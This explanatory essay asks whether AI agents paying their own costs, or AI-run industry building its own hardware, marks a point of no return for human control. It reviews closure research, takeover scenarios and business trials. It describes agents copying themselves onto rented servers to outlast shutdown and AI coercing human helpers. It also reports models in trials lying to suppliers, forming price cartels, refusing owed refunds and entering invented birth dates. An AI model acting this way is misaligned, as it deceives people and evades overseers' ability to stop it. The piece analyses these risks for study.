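# AI that pays its own way and AI that builds its own hardware: which stage is the point of no return?

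## Two kinds of independence, and what a point of no return means

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on machines that people build, power and repair. Researchers who study how humans might lose control of AI therefore want to know how much of that help an AI system could do without. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, might earn enough from online work to rent the servers it runs on. It would no longer need an owner to pay its bills, but it would still depend on the miners, chip engineers, electricians, truck drivers and everyone else behind a working computer. A complex of AI systems and robots might do without those workers too, by mining and refining ore, turning it into chips and assembling new servers with no human involvement at any step.

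The agent has digital self-sufficiency, which means it covers its own running costs and operates without an owner's help, using computers, power and services that people still provide. The complex has industrial self-sufficiency, which means AI systems and their machines maintain, replace and multiply their own hardware without human labour, physical or mental. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether either kind of self-sufficiency would mark a point of no return, after which people could no longer recover control, and some place that point at a stage in between.

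### What an agent that pays its way still takes from people

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels on the way to a fully independent agent. At the lowest level a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the money, and can end the whole thing by stopping the process. At the next level the agent controls its own funds, for instance through a cryptocurrency wallet, and breaks even. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as

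$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a week, and the left side is the revenue it can expect on average. C is everything the agent spends in that period: the costs of running the AI model, using outside tools, and renting computers and storage, plus transaction fees and money wasted on failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition on average can still go broke in a bad week, so it also needs reserves.

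An agent at this level has money but runs on one host or through one account, so anyone who shuts that down disables the agent, whatever its balance. At the third level, the agent gets around this by renting new machines and copying itself onto them. The copies persist as a group if new ones appear faster than people take old ones down. At the fourth level, the agent can also revise its own strategies and code as platforms change their rules.

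Even a fourth-level agent makes no machines. It can move from one rented computer to another, so it doesn't depend on any single provider, but it still needs someone to rent from. Everything that goes into C is a payment to somebody. Crews run the grid that supplies the electricity. Chip factories make the processors and their replacements. Technicians swap failed drives and power supplies, and other people maintain the network cables. The agent can use a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank or a verified identity, but it then depends on sellers of computing who accept cryptocurrency.

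The agent also needs hosts, platforms and governments to keep letting it trade, whether because they approve, because they have not noticed, or because stopping it seems more trouble than it is worth. Even with money, it can buy only what others are willing to sell.

### Closure

Engineers measure the independence of a factory that copies itself by its closure, which is the share of its parts, materials and work that it supplies itself. Much of the thinking about closure comes from space research, where anything a factory cannot make has to arrive by rocket.

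*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains closure by imagining a factory broken down into its components. If the factory cannot make all of them, it lacks closure in parts. More broadly, a system needs closure in matter (it can work materials in all the necessary ways), energy (it can power the work) and information (it can direct the work). A lunar factory might make all its own parts and still lack closure in information if operators on Earth steer its robots.

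Closing the gaps is laborious. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), which came out of a NASA study, proposed an automated factory on the Moon that could build duplicates of itself. According to Freitas and Merkle, the NASA team asked whether the factory could make each part, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. Wherever the answer was no, the designers had to add a machine, whose own parts could open new gaps.

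Preliminary studies of manufacturing in space, which Freitas and Merkle also review, put attainable closure at 90 to 96 percent for particular products. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that a body needs but cannot make. Microchips are the main example, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) also consider nearly full closure vastly easier than full closure, for the same reason. They add that the missing few percent become a heavy burden as the industry grows. If each new factory needs 4 percent of its mass from outside, ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 new ones need outside supplies of about 41 times the mass of the original.

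These percentages come from designs on paper and from manufacturing systems that did not have to copy themselves. They also make the task look easier than it would be for AI. A plant making solar cells on the Moon can import its microchips, which are small and light. But chips are an AI industry's main product, so a system that makes 96 percent of itself by mass and none of its own chips still lacks the hardest part. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) argues that simplifying the design does not avoid the problem, because a simpler system generally needs more complex inputs. A more complex system can generally start from simpler inputs, even raw ore, but it has more to reproduce, including any microprocessors its robots need or high-energy lasers its printers need.

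Full closure is possible when people do the work. Freitas and Merkle point out that American factories, taken together, can produce more factories, and they count such an economy as self-replicating even though people run it. About a century ago, Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, also run by human workers, came close to full closure in car parts, with ore from Ford's own mines and rubber from its plantations in Brazil. Closing the industrial loop in the sense that matters for AI also requires machines to do every step from mine to working chip and robot, and the loop must be able to make those machines itself. The existing economy shows that a closed set of parts is physically possible, but it is much weaker evidence that machines could run the set alone.

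### A test in which everyone dies

Ajeya Cotra's essay *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, makes industrial self-sufficiency a milestone for forecasters. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wanted a milestone that was harder to weaken by redefinition than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental work. The milestone is "a completely self-sufficient AI population", which consists of AI systems, their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. A population would count as self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, its AI systems could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely, up to hard physical limits.

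Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had earlier offered a similar working definition of AGI. According to Coinlive, he counts an AI as AGI if it could carry on civilisation by itself, once loaded into robot bodies, after all humans vanished. He conceded that this would be very hard to measure.

The two definitions differ on robots. Buterin's scenario supplies the robot bodies, so the only question is what the AI could do with them. In Cotra's version, the bodies, mines and chip factories must already exist, and AI systems must already be able to operate them. Suppose AI systems could in principle build and maintain power stations through robots, but people had kept that work for themselves. If everyone then died, the AI systems would have to build and deploy enough robots to save the grid before it failed. They might not manage it, although Planned Obsolescence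 leaves open that they would find some ingenious way to do so. The same AI model could therefore pass Cotra's test in a heavily automated world and fail it in one where people still do the physical work.

Cotra counts this as an advantage because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains quickly once AI can do the work. That expectation is disputable, and anyone who rejects it should distinguish the date when AI becomes capable enough from the date when the machinery is in place. For a while, nobody may be able to tell whether the milestone has passed. Robots would be everywhere, but a few people would still do odd jobs along the AI production stack (everything from mines to data centres that AI hardware requires), and no one would know how replaceable they were. The only decisive test would be to see whether production continued without people, which nobody would choose to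 try.

Cotra's test requires AI systems both to survive and to multiply. To survive, they would have to repair and eventually replace their power equipment, buildings and chips. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies onto the hardware they had. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Przemyslaw Chojecki, 2025) makes a similar distinction between "maintenance" and "expansion" closure, though mainly for the performance of software agents.

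The gap between the two is narrower than it first looks, because chips wear out. Over a long enough period, even an AI population of constant size needs a working chip factory. But AI systems with robots, a secure power supply and a large store of spare parts could keep running for a while after their human suppliers were gone, even if they were far from closure.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Hiroshi Yamakawa, 2024) argues that the ability to sustain oneself in the physical world is separate from intelligence, and lists 21 technologies it would require, including self-repair, spare-parts supply and a lasting source of energy. Yamakawa drew up the list in conversation with ChatGPT, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

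### A test in which people refuse

Cotra's thought experiment removes everyone at once, which takes away both the workers and the opposition. In a real struggle for control, people would probably be alive and deciding whether to cooperate. That suggests another test, which is whether the AI systems could carry on if people refused to keep working for them and tried to stop them. AI systems could pass either test and fail the other.

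AI systems might be unable to survive human extinction and yet have little to fear from people refusing to work for them. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly hold firm control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. It might pay them, threaten them, deceive them about whom they were working for, or find willing helpers. This would be easier if it needed fewer people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra remarks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. It would also be easier if those people didn't need special skills. Lee imagines a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI model tells them exactly what to do, so that the AI wouldn't have to find trained specialists. He does not think people would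 put up with this, or at least hopes they would not.

The opposite case, in which AI could outlast humanity but not withstand an attack by it, gets less attention. Robots and factories that could keep running in an empty world might still be stopped by people who cut the power lines, blocked the ports or bombed the chip plants. Resisting such attacks takes force as well as the engineering needed to run without people, so even a fully closed industry could be vulnerable, particularly while it was small or all in one place.

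Yamakawa describes this dependence as giving people bargaining power. As long as AI systems cannot sustain themselves, people can trade their physical work for good treatment, and might delay AI self-sufficiency to keep that advantage. Yamakawa also warns that if the AI systems aim at their own survival, holding them back could make the conflict harder to resolve. The advantage depends on people being able to use it, since a billion workers who could stop an AI system by acting together have no leverage if they cannot organise a strike.

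### What a point of no return is

The usual definition in this debate comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), which defines the point of no return as the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was writing about career planning for people who wanted to reduce that risk. They tended to measure how long they had by the years until takeover, when AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes. Kokotajlo thought they should use the point of no return instead, which could come years before any AI is visibly in charge.

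Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rival developers are about to release their own, and there is too little time to talk them out of it. In the second, many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that governments cannot take the danger seriously. None of these AI systems owns a power station or needs to pay its own bills. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, makes the same point about existential risk in general. He argues that we should focus on the time when somebody can still act, which may be well before the disaster.

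The word "day" is a simplification. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo expects influence to drain away over an extended period. In the essay's historical parallel, European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, and other peoples could do little to reverse it, though world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against leaning on the analogy, but it shows how a contest can be largely over before the effects appear in economic figures.

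A point of no return is always specific to an outcome. In a house fire, it becomes too late to save the curtains first, then the house, then the street. It also depends on who is trying and with what equipment. A resident with a bucket runs out of options before the fire brigade does. Kokotajlo uses "we" to mean a small community of people working on AI risk. Governments, which have armies and control over the grid, might still have options after that community has run out.

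For AI, the outcomes fall roughly into three groups. The most extreme is human extinction. Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. This holds for an AI that aims to survive, but Kokotajlo allows that others might cause a catastrophe as an end in itself, or by accident while attempting blackmail. Cotra's requirement also applies only to the moment of the killing. People could lose the ability to prevent it before then, if nobody could stop AI systems that still needed them from becoming self-sufficient.

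Disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, has no such requirement. People could be alive, employed and even physically indispensable, and still have no say in that future. Disempowerment need not involve a hostile AI either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because they trust the results. The paper focuses, however, on AI that seeks power, on the grounds that recovery is harder when a system resists correction.

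Some harms are large, but people recover from them. A self-funding agent might run a fraud across several countries for months before its hosts shut it down. Many victims would not get their money back, but people would remain in charge. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviation" is a modest harm that people contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in extinction. The playbook leaves disempowerment off the scale as too uncertain to place, which is unfortunate because much of the dispute is about disempowerment.

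Official definitions of "loss of control" differ. Stix and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat it as necessarily irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report uses the term only for cases with no clear path to regaining control. People using different definitions could therefore agree on all the facts about an escaped AI agent and still disagree about whether anyone had lost control of it.

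Political will makes a point of no return harder to identify. *AI timelines and points of no return*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still switch the AI systems off but governments lack the will to do it. One participant objects that will comes and goes, so its absence today cannot make anything final. The objection is partly right, because a soft point becomes a hard one only if something stops the will from returning in time. This could happen if AI systems influence what people believe, or if society has come to rely on them so heavily that switching them off would itself be a disaster.

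### The candidate stages

Between an agent that rents a server and an industry that makes servers from ore, four stages are candidates for the point of no return:

- Digital self-sufficiency, when AI systems can pay for their own operation and no longer need an owner.
- Political or economic control, when AI systems make the decisions that count while people still do the physical work.
- Dependence on only a few people, when machines do nearly everything and the remaining human helpers are few enough to coerce, hire or win over.
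- Full closure, when AI systems and their machines can maintain and multiply their own hardware with no human labour at all.

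## Trials in which AI systems run a business or cover their own costs

An agent that only breaks even can keep itself going. To multiply it has to earn a surplus, because the surplus pays for further copies. With R and C standing for revenue and costs as in the break-even condition above, here over a month, and K for the price of starting one more copy, the number of months it needs to fund that copy is

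$$T = \frac{K}{R - C}$$

If C is larger than R, the agent never funds a copy and lasts only as long as its savings.

Suppose an agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026. Its maker, Anthropic, charges $8 for every million tokens (word fragments) the model reads and $40 for every million it writes, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. An agent that reads 40 million tokens a month and writes 8 million pays $640. Another $360 for advertising, web hosting, fees and refunds brings its monthly costs, C, to $1,000. Suppose it earns $1,300 a month, roughly the rate at which Fable 5.2's small online businesses made sales in a late-2026 trial described below. That leaves a monthly surplus of $300. If a new copy needs one month's costs in hand before it starts to earn, the cost of starting a copy, K, is $1,000, and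 the agent can pay it after about three months and ten days.

The token counts and the $360 are guesses, and small changes make a large difference. If income falls by a tenth, the wait for a second copy grows to nearly six months. If it falls by a quarter, the agent loses money and can't fund a second copy. An agent could instead rent a server and run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It would then typically pay by the hour whether or not it had customers, so a slow month would hurt its finances more.

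### A simulated vending business

Most of the controlled evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models by having them run businesses. Its first benchmark, Vending-Bench, simulated a vending machine, and early models sometimes behaved erratically. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, the founders recall a Claude model that tried to call the FBI over the machine's $2 daily fee.

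The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, orders stock, moves it from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. A model that fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt.

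Scores have climbed quickly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* gives just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leader. By late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs also gives the price of the computing behind three of the scores, so the formula above can be applied to them. The last column assumes that a copy needs $500 in starting money plus a year's computing, and that profit arrives evenly through the year.

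| Model | Average final balance | Computing for one simulated year | Profit after computing | Time to fund a second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 | 34 days |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 | 16 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 | 43 days |

On these figures, computing is a minor expense, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol could multiply about twice as fast as the model that beat it. But the income in the table is simulated, while the computing bill, which Andon Labs paid, is real. The calculation also assumes that each copy gets its own machine, in a new location with its own customers. When Andon Labs put the September models at one location, in four games among GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7, each finished with 12 to 27 percent less than it had made alone. Copies of a single agent would also earn less if they all sold the same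 thing to the same people.

GPT-6 Astra, the best model, makes about a quarter of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would make in the year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats that estimate, which comes from a calculation, not from people who played the game.

The newer models also earn some of their income through conduct that could lose a real business its suppliers or its payment accounts. Andon Labs caught Opus 5.5 multiplying the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and telling a new supplier that these were its old prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its competitive games. The simulation has no courts, and no card company can cut the agent off. Dishonesty is evidently not necessary for a high score, since GPT-6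 Astra holds the top score and never lied in its runs.

The models may not have behaved as they would in a real business. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models had identified the setting as a simulation, and that the misconduct findings are closer to separate observations than to a firm ranking of reliability. An agent might be more careful with real money and customers, but it might equally do worse, because real customers can behave in ways the simulation's designers didn't anticipate.

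### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs set up Project Vend in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025 to test an AI system with real customers. For about a month, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet called Claudius ran a small shop there with orders to make a profit. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, it had a web search tool, a notes tool and a way to talk to customers over Slack, the office messaging service. Under its instructions, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

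Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but bad at almost everything else a shop needs to do to make a profit. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold them tungsten cubes, a popular novelty purchase, at a substantial loss. It once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business, but thought better tools and models could fix most of the faults.

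The second phase partly confirmed this. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a move to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, customer-tracking software, a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. Anthropic changed the models and the set-up together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. The Decoder, reviewing the same results, notes that the agent could still be manipulated and was still prone to legal errors.

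Journalists demonstrated the first of these weaknesses in December 2025, when Anthropic installed a similar kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*. One agent ran the kiosk and another acted as its chief executive, with $1,000 to start. Futurism reports that the business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined. Reporters set out to manipulate the agent and got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This was a harsher test than most businesses face, but an agent trading on the open internet would meet some of the same manipulation from people with more to gain.

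Project Vend's finances are weak evidence of whether Claudius could have supported itself, because Anthropic supplied the premises, a stream of curious customers and the model. Andon Labs, which was also running vending machines for other clients, wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff stepped in regularly. One agent had invented happy-hour credits that amounted to lending customers money on terrible terms. A self-funding agent with that record would have run out of money before anyone could upgrade it.

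### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that sells goods such as candles, books and snacks. The company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, prices and decor, and hired the staff. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reports that the founders did not expect the shop to make much money.

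Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*, reported that the shop run by Luna, an AI bot, was down $62,000 after four months. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. It offered an employee an advance through a payment service where it had no account. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna told them not to worry. One worker told the *Times*, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

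In August Luna dismissed a worker for the first time, after the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder before it acted. By mid-September the shop was still losing money, and a visiting reporter from the news site SFGate found no customers there.

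These losses are weaker evidence against digital self-sufficiency than they seem. Rent alone is about $250 a day, and a human owner might well have failed in the same premises. An agent that only needed to cover its server costs would have no reason to open a boutique. The shop is better evidence about management, because it shows how much a current agent relies on the people around it. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits, and employs and pays the staff, so their wages do not depend on Luna's judgement.

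Andon Labs had similar troubles with a café in Stockholm, which it handed to another agent, Mona, in spring 2026. Mona had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In its first week of ordering stock, it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its odder purchases on a shelf for customers, according to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Mistakes like these come partly from having no physical experience of the kitchen, and an agent selling only digital services would make fewer of them.

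### Fifteen online businesses

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, is the closest thing so far to a test of digital self-sufficiency. Three models each devised and founded five online businesses, without shops or shop staff. They had $1,000 for each business and sold to real customers for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) describes the terms in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The models could not send unsolicited sales messages. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and offer something that customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

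All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, would not accept websites' sign-up terms, and requested human help 21 times. It also applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers who were ready to pay.

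Fable 5.2 was the only model that sold steadily, and its results are the most useful for judging how far away breaking even is. Its five businesses took in $698 and lost about $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,711. They spent roughly $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Its funeral-programme business had both the highest revenue of all 15 businesses ($338) and the largest loss ($503).

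Every sale came through Google advertisements. Faisal reports that 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, against about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. If Fable had matched that rate with sales of the same size, it would have taken in about $1,640 and come within $70 of covering its spending across all five businesses. This supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close, but the calculation leaves out the cost of running the models for 77 hours, which Andon Labs paid and did not publish. The example at the start of this section put computing at nearly two-thirds of an agent's costs. If that is roughly right for Fable, it was much further from supporting itself than the advertising figures suggest.

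The trial was also very short, at 77 hours. New businesses often lose money before they find out what sells, and the trial ended before any model had time to drop its failures and put more into its better ideas. It took place just before Christmas, which presumably helped some of the businesses and hurt others. With five businesses per model, a couple of large orders could have reversed the ranking.

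An agent might do better by selling its labour than by founding companies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Clients pay for work below that standard, particularly if it is cheap and fast, so the result does not rule out an income from freelancing. But it suggests that an agent would need someone to check its work or have to accept low prices.

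### Which failures newer models have overcome

Models have improved most at avoiding bad purchase prices. In the earlier Vending-Bench 2 runs that Futurism describes, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks, and once paid a supplier that had gone out of business. The leading models now bargain persistently or find another supplier. In the real-money trial, however, Fable 5.2 kept paying for advertising that cost more than it brought in.

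Models also lose track less often than they used to, at least in simulation. Andon Labs finds that the top models keep working at the same rate throughout the simulated year, which earlier models often could not do. Luna's forgotten policy shows that the problem persisted in a real shop in 2026, but Luna started out on a weaker model than the current top ones. A three-day trial is too short to show whether those models would remember their own rules after four months of interruptions from staff and customers.

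There is less reason to think that models have learned to resist persuasion. Project Vend made money in its second phase, but people could still manipulate its agent, and Luna gave in to its employees on nearly everything. In the simulation, several newer models go to the other extreme and withhold refunds they owe. But a simulated customer asking for a refund is much easier to resist than a room of reporters, and Andon Labs' online businesses were probably not open long enough to attract anyone determined to exploit them.

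A new problem with the newest models is how they respond when a website asks who they are. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable 5.2 refused to do so on the grounds that it would be a false statement about identity. The models did not face the most important identity checks because Andon Labs provided the bank accounts and payment services. It also provided the computing. Government testers have found that AI agents are getting better at some of the tasks involved in copying themselves and acquiring resources, but none of these business trials required an agent to obtain its own accounts or pay for its own computing, as an agent without a sponsor must.

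## Autonomous agents in the open economy and what people can withdraw from them

Outside the business trials, several projects have put agents on the open internet with their own budgets and required them to cover their own costs. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented case, in which six agents ran in Japan for about twelve weeks from late March 2026. The agents had no assigned task beyond staying in operation. Every call to the underlying AI model drew on a budget that started at $600, and an empty budget counted as death. None of the agents earned enough to keep going, so from May 9 the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day.

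Around day 79, an agent called sami collected its essays into a short book and put it on sale. About a week later, a stranger bought a copy for $5, which Masumori and colleagues count as the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own. At $15 a day, that would pay for eight hours of running the agent.

Even this required the researchers to open accounts, repair failures and build changes that the agents asked for. The researchers blame the poor earnings partly on an internet designed for human users. But they also found that the agents were much better at solving a problem someone gave them than at finding one whose solution would help them survive.

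A blog post in sami's name, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife), gives different figures, with an income of $50, all from one early contract to build a bot. The researchers' figures are more reliable because they kept the budget logs, but the post describes what happened to the agent's other attempts to earn money. One publishing site banned its account, another suspended it, and a marketplace for AI agents rejected every bid. Within 40 days all five of its ways of earning money had failed, apparently because of routine moderation and lack of demand rather than any attempt to shut the agent down.

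Automaton, launched in February 2026, involved far more agents and left much poorer records. It is open-source software from Conway Research, whose founder uses the name Sigil. Each agent gets a cryptocurrency wallet, buys its own server time and AI model use, and can pay for child agents once it makes a profit. Sigil's description of the software includes the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The project had more than 18,000 registered agents within days, according to *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (Nancy, PANews, 2026).

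A registered agent may not be running or earning money. One user who ran the software for 14 days reported that it had completed 276 goals and spent $39.26 on AI model use without earning anything. Tiphis presents the post *Surviving as an AI Agent* as the work of an agent on Conway's servers. According to the post, the agent had run for over 230 hours, had $7.61 of credit left and had started 371 child agents, none of which was still running. The post lists ways to earn money but gives no revenue figure, and it ends with a request for tips from readers.

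Build or Die (2026), a similar service, keeps a public list of agents that ran out of money. Five that stopped in May 2026 had lasted between 152 and 950 activity cycles, and the one that lasted longest never had a customer. The list leaves out agents that are doing well, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate.

The large sums in this field have come from speculators. Automaton's supporters launched a token called CONWAY, whose total market value briefly passed $11 million before falling sharply. That value reflected what people would pay for the token, not what the agents had earned. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes an agent, Terminal of Truths, whose holdings of a joke cryptocurrency rose above $1 million in value as the agent promoted it. If the agent could sell at that price, the money would cover costs of $1,000 a month for more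 than 80 years. An agent might therefore fund itself for a long time without a useful product. But it would have to attract speculators, and thousands of copies could not all expect to do that.

Qu and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. But in April 2026 they judged that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods. The OpenLife and Automaton records give no reason to change that judgement.

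### Payments between agents

Payment records might reveal successful agents that nobody has written about. Many agents use x402, a standard that lets software buy web services with USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments, totaling $44.1 million, on one blockchain, Base, over 280 days to June 2026.

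Most of this was not meaningful trade. In 21 percent of the payments, money went from a wallet back to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64 percent passed between linked wallets, such as those with the same original funder. Companies that relay the payments cover the transaction fees, so a user can inflate the count at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues conclude that independent trade totaled between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure covers payments shown to have reached a service they could name, and the upper figure covers all payments they could not show to be fictitious. Listings in the main catalogue of services pointed to 811 distinct recipients on Base, and only 249 of them had ever earned at least $10.

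More recently, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found $639,049 in payments from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers over 30 days to early August 2026. That averages about $7.60 per seller for the month, before costs. A few sellers could be earning far more, but the data don't separate autonomous agents from ordinary services that people run.

Counts of registered agents are even less informative. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 identities in a public registry for AI agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains in May. Only 3, 4 and 15 percent of the registrations on the respective blockchains had both a valid registration file and a live service. That leaves roughly 12,000 possible agents, any of which may have no customers.

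### Hiring people for errands

An agent with money but no body can try to hire someone. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents and people post paid tasks, including physical ones. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the site on February 20, when it reported 539,000 registered workers, and found 303 public tasks, or about one for every 1,800 workers. Software had posted 99 of them through channels meant for programs, though a person may have been directing the software. One of those 99 tasks was to deliver an item to someone in Barcelona at a set time.

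Requesters had marked 37 of the 303 tasks as completed, but 35 of those listed no hired worker. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes the same month from a worker's perspective and reports that its writer earned nothing.

The market had more listings by May 31, when YeckehZaare collected 981 for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026). All but one came from RentAHuman, and two rival sites were nearly empty. Requesters had cancelled 531 of the 981. Removing advertisements and other non-tasks left 779, of which 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester. Those 72 tasks were posted under only 20 displayed names. Three-quarters of the 72 required some physical action, compared with 45 percent of tasks with a human label. However, the labels are unreliable because users or the platform supply them.

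Agents have so far hired few people, if any, for physical work, but the number of sign-ups is some evidence that an AI system with money could find willing helpers. However, someone who will photograph a building or deliver a parcel for $25 can't necessarily repair a transformer, and a self-funding agent would need its helpers to keep turning up.

### Who controls each support

A wallet does not protect an agent from the administrators of the servers it runs on, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out.

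Even a system designed to have no operator can depend on a few people. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a fleet of servers that share freely licensed videos and rent new servers. The servers follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. In a simulation, €10,000 grew the fleet to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, the fleet survived the full 510 days of the test. But all the servers came from one marketplace and checked one online code repository for updates every minute. The marketplace could have refused to rent to the fleet, and whoever controlled the repository could have changed or stopped every server at once.

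An agent that uses a language model has at least six supports that somebody could withdraw:

| Support | Who controls it | How soon withdrawal takes effect | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Its developer, unless the agent runs a downloaded copy | Minutes | Little for one customer; widespread disruption if the developer withdraws the model |
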